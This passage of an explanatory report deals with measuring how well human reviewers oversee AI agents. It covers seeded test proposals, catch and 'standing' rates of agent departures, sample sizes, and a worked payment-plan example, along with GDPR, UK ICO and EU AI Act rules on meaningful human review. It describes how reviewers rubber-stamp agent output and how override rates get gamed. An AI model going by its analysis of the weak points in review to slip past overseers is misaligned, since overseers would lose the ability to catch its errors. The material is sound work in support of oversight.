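Airports submitted incomplete reports on projected images in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014 because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, according to the trade publication HSToday. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, and the TSA agreed. GAO later reported that the TSA had found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, and that a separate inspector's tests in 2017 had found deficiencies in officers' performance. A company that seeds its reviewers' work should check that every seed and every answer reaches the log, and have somebody outside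 the team run some of the tests.

### Testing the people who approve an AI agent's work

When a tester seeds a coding agent's prompts with false proposals, the software must block each one whatever the reviewer answers, then restore the agent's real proposal so that work can continue. The analyst should leave the seeds out of the ordinary override rate, because ten caught seeds among 1,000 prompts would raise a rate of 3% to nearly 4%.

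Good seeds resemble the departures the agent actually makes. The tester can collect examples from earlier rejections, rollbacks and audits. Seeds taken only from earlier rejections would be too easy to catch, because somebody has already caught them all.

The mix of seeds also affects the estimated standing rate. Suppose 80% of an agent's departures are misunderstandings of the task, of which reviewers catch 40%, and 20% are dangerous commands, of which they catch 13.6%. Reviewers would then catch about 35% of all departures, leaving a standing rate of about 65%. A test seeded only with dangerous commands would put that rate at 86%. The 65% figure alone doesn't show that dangerous commands usually get through, so it is best to report each kind separately.

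*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, would make such tests part of how banks describe their agents. It proposes that every agent have a standard record of what it may do, where, and under which controls. Hsu is a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The draft sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In T2, a person approves every important action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

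To claim T2, a bank would have to show that its staff take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Having software that asks for approval would not be enough. The draft also describes "habituation testing", in which the bank periodically inserts harmless but materially wrong proposals, such as entering the wrong income for a loan applicant, and intercepts them before they take effect. If the staff consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings.

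Like the standing rate, this judges an agent's freedom by what its reviewers do. But the draft gives no catch rate that separates T2 from T3. Hsu and colleagues say this needs field testing, and they leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Reviewers who catch 60% of departures and reviewers who catch 95% might both qualify for T2, although the first group lets through eight times as many. Reporting the standing rate beside the tier would show that difference.

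Banks would also run many of the tests themselves. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and a bank that writes its own seeds can easily write obvious ones. Their highest level of assurance requires a qualified outside assessor to run the tests, but the draft does not yet specify who would qualify.

### How many seeds a test needs

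The number of seeds depends on how precise the catch rate has to be. For a margin of error d at the usual 95% confidence level, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d².

Estimating a catch rate near 13.6% to within two percentage points takes about 1,130 seeds, which is about the size of Anthropic's experiment. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Expected catch rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
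|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 46 | 181 | 1,129 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

A team that answers 1,000 prompts a month and replaces 1% of them with seeded ones would need more than nine years to collect 1,130 answers to seeded prompts. It could use more seeds, but people overlook fewer targets when targets are common. A catch rate measured with many seeds therefore applies only while the seeding continues.

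Small tests are often enough. If reviewers approve all of 30 seeds, their catch rate is very probably below 10%, and no more seeds are needed to show that review is failing. Precision in s also matters less when coverage is low. If people review a quarter of the agent's decisions, a two-point error in the catch rate changes the standing rate by only half a point.

The formula for n assumes that every answer is independent, as when each of 1,130 people answers one seed. Answers by the same person tend to be alike, so a thousand answers from five reviewers mostly describe those five. If each person answers m seeds, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten seeds each and ρ = 0.1, the tester needs about 2,150 seeds instead of 1,130.

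When the aim is to estimate the departure rate, adding seeds may not be the best use of effort. The error in the corrected estimate comes from the samples used to measure R, s and f, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* notes that enlarging the samples for s or f can sometimes help more than enlarging the main sample. A team with thousands of logged decisions and 50 second opinions would usually do better to collect more second opinions.

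### Reviewers who expect a test

Reviewers may look for signs of a test instead of judging the proposal. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that airport officers could learn to look for badly placed test images rather than weapons. The nine officers they interviewed said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a delay, gave a test away. Seeded proposals for a coding agent should also resemble real ones, because reviewers can easily recognise a proposal that arrives unusually late or names a file that doesn't exist. The tester can ask reviewers afterwards which proposals they suspected were tests, and calculate the catch rate with and without those.

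Keeping the tests secret can also stop people from recognising them, but it means deceiving staff about their own work. Complete secrecy is unnecessary. Airport officers know that the computer inserts images of weapons, but not when, and they still miss some. An employer can likewise announce that there will be tests and explain each one right after the reviewer answers. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, so the catch rate will apply to announced testing and may be too high for a team that never tests.

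Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. Such safeguards also make statistical sense, because a few seeds reveal little about one person. A reviewer who catches half of all departures has about a 5% chance of catching two or fewer out of ten seeds. In a team of 20 equally good reviewers, at least one would probably score that low by chance. Fear of punishment could also distort the measurement, because a worried reviewer can catch more seeds by rejecting more of everything. The tester should therefore report the false rejection rate with the catch rate.

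### When nobody agrees on what the principal wanted

All these procedures require someone to decide which proposals were departures. This is fairly easy with seeds, since the tester can choose proposals that nobody would defend, but it is harder in second reviews and audits. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. They agreed on 72, but one flagged 15 conversations as defective (19%) and the other flagged nine (11%). In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect, so more careful reading would have settled most of them.

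Other disagreements concern what the principal wanted. A user who asked for "a quick fix" may or may not mind that the agent left an old function in place. Cuellar addressed a similar problem for officials whose powers have no clear legal standard. He suggested that auditors look first to the relevant laws, then to the officials' own public statements, and write a reasonable standard themselves if neither is enough. An auditor of an AI agent could start with the user's instructions and the project's written rules, and ask the user only about cases they don't settle. The user should answer before learning how the choice turned out, because a bad result can make a reasonable choice look unacceptable.

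Some cases will remain in dispute, so the analyst can report the defect rate as a range. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, both people flagged the same eight conversations, and together they flagged 16, which gives a defect rate between 10% and 20%. If the principal is a team whose members want different things, the range may stay wide even if everyone reads the cases carefully.

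## A worked assessment, and how to report it

In this invented example, an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to decide whether customers who owe money may pay in instalments. The supplier is the principal and has a written policy on who qualifies. In September the agent makes 10,000 of these decisions, all of them consequential for the customer. Of these, 4,000 involve £300 or less and take effect at once. Clerks review the other 6,000 before they take effect. The clerks reject 180 decisions, which is 3% of those they review and 1.8% of all decisions.

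### From 180 rejections to a standing rate

During the month, the supplier slips 500 seeded departures, such as a refusal for a customer who plainly qualifies, into the clerks' work. The clerks catch 100 of them, a catch rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 24%. The supplier leaves the seeded departures out of the override rate.

Senior staff then judge the 180 rejected decisions again, mixed with approved ones so they can't tell which is which. They find that 60 of the rejections were unwarranted because the agent had applied the policy correctly, so the clerks stopped 120 real departures. If that was 20% of the departures they saw, they saw about 600 and let 480 through. The departure rate among reviewed decisions is 10%, and the false rejection rate is 60 out of 5,400, or 1.1%.

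No clerk saw the other 4,000 decisions, so the supplier audits a random sample of 400 and finds 40 departures. This suggests about 400 departures among the unreviewed decisions.

| | Departures | Acceptable decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and rejected | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Reviewed and approved | 480 | 5,340 | 5,820 |
| Never reviewed | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

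The standing rate is 80% where there is review, 100% where there is none, and 88% over all decisions. The formula gives the same overall result, since 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88.

Given the uncertainty in the seeded test alone, the reviewed decisions could include about 500 to 720 departures, and the overall standing rate could be between 86% and 90%. The error could be larger if the seeds were easier to spot than real departures. If the clerks caught only 15% of real departures, they saw 800 and missed 680, so the standing rate under review is 85%.

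The overall standing rate also depends on the audit. If the audit had found 20 departures instead of 40, the estimate for all the unreviewed decisions would be about 200. The clerks would then have seen three-quarters of all departures while reviewing only 60% of decisions, and the overall standing rate would be 85%.

### The rejections halve

In October the agent makes another 10,000 decisions and the clerks again review 6,000, but they reject only 90, or 1.5%. If the false rejection rate is still 1.1%, either a better agent or tired clerks could explain the drop.

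| | Better agent | Tired clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Departure rate among reviewed decisions | about 2% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 5% |
| Departures rejected | 25 | 30 |
| Acceptable decisions rejected | 65 | 60 |
| All rejections | 90 | 90 |
| Departures approved | 99 | 570 |
| Standing rate under review | 80% | 95% |

Fewer false rejections could not have caused the whole fall. At September's departure and catch rates, the clerks would have made about 120 warranted rejections, which is already more than 90.

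Judging the rejected decisions again would hardly help the supplier choose between the two explanations. Senior staff would expect to find 25 warranted rejections out of 90 if the agent had improved and 30 if the clerks were tired, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

A new seeded test would settle whether the agent has improved or the clerks are tired, and it can be much smaller than the first. Out of 50 seeds, clerks as alert as before would catch about ten, and tired ones two or three. If the supplier treats six or more catches as a sign that the clerks are still alert, it has less than a 5% chance of being wrong under either explanation. The supplier could also have senior staff examine 200 approved decisions. They should find about three departures if the agent has improved and 19 if the clerks are tired, provided they notice what the clerks missed.

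Both things may have happened. Suppose the supplier repeats the full test and the clerks catch 50 of 500 seeds, or 10%. The departure rate would then be about 4.4%, and about 236 departures would have got past the clerks, compared with 480 in September. Fewer customers would have received a wrong decision, although the standing rate under review rose from 80% to 90%. The supplier should still worry about the clerks, because they would stop only one in ten of the mistakes a faulty new version of the agent made.

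### What a published figure must carry

Someone who reads that "people reject 3% of the agent's decisions" can't reconstruct any of this. The table lists what the supplier would have to publish with the figure.

| Item | September's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and kind of override | One payment-plan decision, rejected by a clerk before it takes effect | A rate per customer or per working day would be different |
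| Total | 10,000 decisions, 6,000 of them reviewed | The same 180 rejections are 3% or 1.8% |
| Coverage | 60%: every decision above £300 | Departures that nobody reviews always stand |
| Catch rate and interval | 20% (17% to 24%), from 500 seeds | Without it, 3% fits careful and careless clerks alike |
| False rejections | 1.1% of acceptable decisions | Some overrides stop good work |
| Rollback window | 44 decisions reversed within 30 days | A longer window would probably find more |
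| Stakes | Money owed, with larger debts shown separately | Many small cases can hide a few serious ones |

If all 44 reversed decisions were departures, 836 of the original 1,000 (84%) still stand. Most of those reversals probably began with customers' complaints, which would not reveal instalment plans granted in error. The supplier should therefore report what prompted the reversals as well as their number.

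Some of these items already appear in the audit toolkit published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The toolkit's *Human review* page advises organisations to log each override with its reason, to document how they sample decisions for testing and how many they sample, and to set an acceptable error rate in advance. It also recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload, so it would be useful to add the number of decisions each clerk handles in a day to the table.

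The supplier could put the main figures in one sentence:

> In September, clerks reviewed 6,000 of the agent's 10,000 payment-plan decisions, all those above £300. They rejected 180, which is 3.0% of those reviewed and 1.8% of all decisions. They caught 100 of 500 seeded departures (20%, 95% interval 17% to 24%) and wrongly rejected about 1.1% of acceptable decisions. Clerks therefore failed to catch an estimated 88% of departures. The supplier reversed another 44 decisions within 30 days.

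Many published figures are just the raw rate. A reader who knows only that people rejected 180 of 10,000 decisions can conclude that people could reject decisions and sometimes did, and that this review stopped at most 180 departures. A reader who also knows that coverage was 60% can place the standing rate between 40% and 98.2%, as long as departures reach the clerks as often as other decisions do and the clerks reject bad decisions at least as readily as good ones. If departures reach the clerks more or less often than other decisions do, the true rate may lie outside that range. The reader still can't conclude that the agent is reliable, that the clerks are careful, or that one supplier's agent has more freedom than another's. A change in the raw rate is a reason to look for a cause, which may be the agent, the clerks or the mix of cases.

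### What the law expects of a human reviewer

Some rules in European data protection law depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It doesn't cover a coding agent's choice of software library, but it may well cover a refusal to let somebody pay an electricity bill in instalments.

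An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". European guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

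In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice relied on something close to an override rate in a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The lenders' low rate of departure from the score was therefore evidence that SCHUFA was really making the decision, although lenders who checked every case and agreed with the score would have left a similar record.

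The United Kingdom's own version of Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026 and generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, according to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer assesses the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, has the authority to change the decision, takes account of the relevant data, and understands the system's logic and limits. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final guidance later this year.

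These criteria apply to each decision separately, so the supplier can't offset its 4,000 unreviewed decisions against the 6,000 its clerks saw. If the decisions are significant, all 4,000 are solely automated. The random audit doesn't change this, because the ICO considers spot checks insufficient. Rollbacks don't change it either, because a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect. A rollback may reduce the number of departures that stand, but the agent still made the original decision alone.

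The 6,000 reviewed decisions are harder to classify. An older page of ICO guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, describes analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject a system's output as a key part of monitoring risk. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high approval rate therefore doesn't settle the question by itself. The clerks approved 97% of decisions in September, but they were about 18 times as likely to reject a departure as an acceptable decision, which would be very unlikely if they hadn't examined some of them. They still missed four out of five departures. The guidance does not set a catch rate for meaningful review, so a regulator would have to weigh the seeded test alongside the clerks' training, workload and records.

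The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The requirement for meaningful human involvement also covers AI agents. The law firm Knights, in *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future*, quotes British regulators as saying that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic" and that a business is responsible if an agent it uses breaks the law.

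Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, July 2026 wording). Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A reviewer could have all these powers and still approve everything. The article sets no minimum number of overrides, but a seeded test would be good evidence of whether the oversight is effective in practice.

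For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt. If each person catches 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If they overlook exactly the same ones, the second person adds nothing. We therefore learn little about the standing rate from evidence that two people checked each match, unless somebody also tests how often both miss the same error.

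### When the override rate becomes a target

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes measuring the override rate, or how often reviewers reject an algorithm's result, as a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. It suggests following up with "mystery shopping", a form of seeded test, and with cases that reviewers decide without the algorithm, which can show how much it influences them. If clerks working alone would have disagreed with the agent in 15% of cases, but they reject only 3% when they see its answer first, they are probably deferring to it. The authority announced its final guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI*, which warns that human intervention should not be merely symbolic.

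Merely recording overrides can discourage people from making them. The Polish job centre clerks changed only 0.58% of the computer's profiles. Their handbook said that the system logged every change, according to the authority's draft. A trainer also warned them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

A minimum number of overrides would distort the record in the opposite direction. Suppose a regulator decides that 3% is suspiciously low and requires the supplier's clerks to reject at least 5% of the decisions they review. In September they would have needed 300 rejections, 120 more than they made. The quickest way to reach 300 is to reject approved decisions at random. About 8% of approved decisions are departures, so the clerks would stop ten more departures and reject 110 more acceptable decisions. The standing rate under review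 would fall only from 80% to 78%, while the false rejection rate would nearly triple, to 3.1%.

Suppose another supplier's agent departs from policy in 1% of decisions and the clerks catch every departure. They would reject 60 decisions out of 6,000 and miss the quota, even though they had caught every error. To meet it, they would have to reject 240 sound decisions as well. Both suppliers would then report 5%, and the rate could no longer serve even as a starting point for investigation. Clerks at either company could also meet the quota by rejecting decisions and approving them unchanged a minute later, which would not stop any of them from taking effect.

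Pressure to keep overrides low is more likely where the override rate is used to grade the machine. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report "disengagements", which include occasions when the test driver takes over. They logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*. A company could improve its disengagement rate by making better cars, but also by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

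The department proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that give "a more precise picture" of safety-relevant events, such as notices from police about traffic violations. A December 2025 draft replaced the annual reports with incident reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The department adopted new rules in April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026).

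A regulator that wants a numerical target could set one for the catch rate, as airports do for their security officers. It would also need a limit on false rejections, and somebody outside the company to choose the seeds. The right target would depend on the stakes. The EU's data protection supervisor takes a similar view of oversight in general, calling for more formal and robust procedures where a decision puts people's rights at high risk and accepting lighter ones elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).
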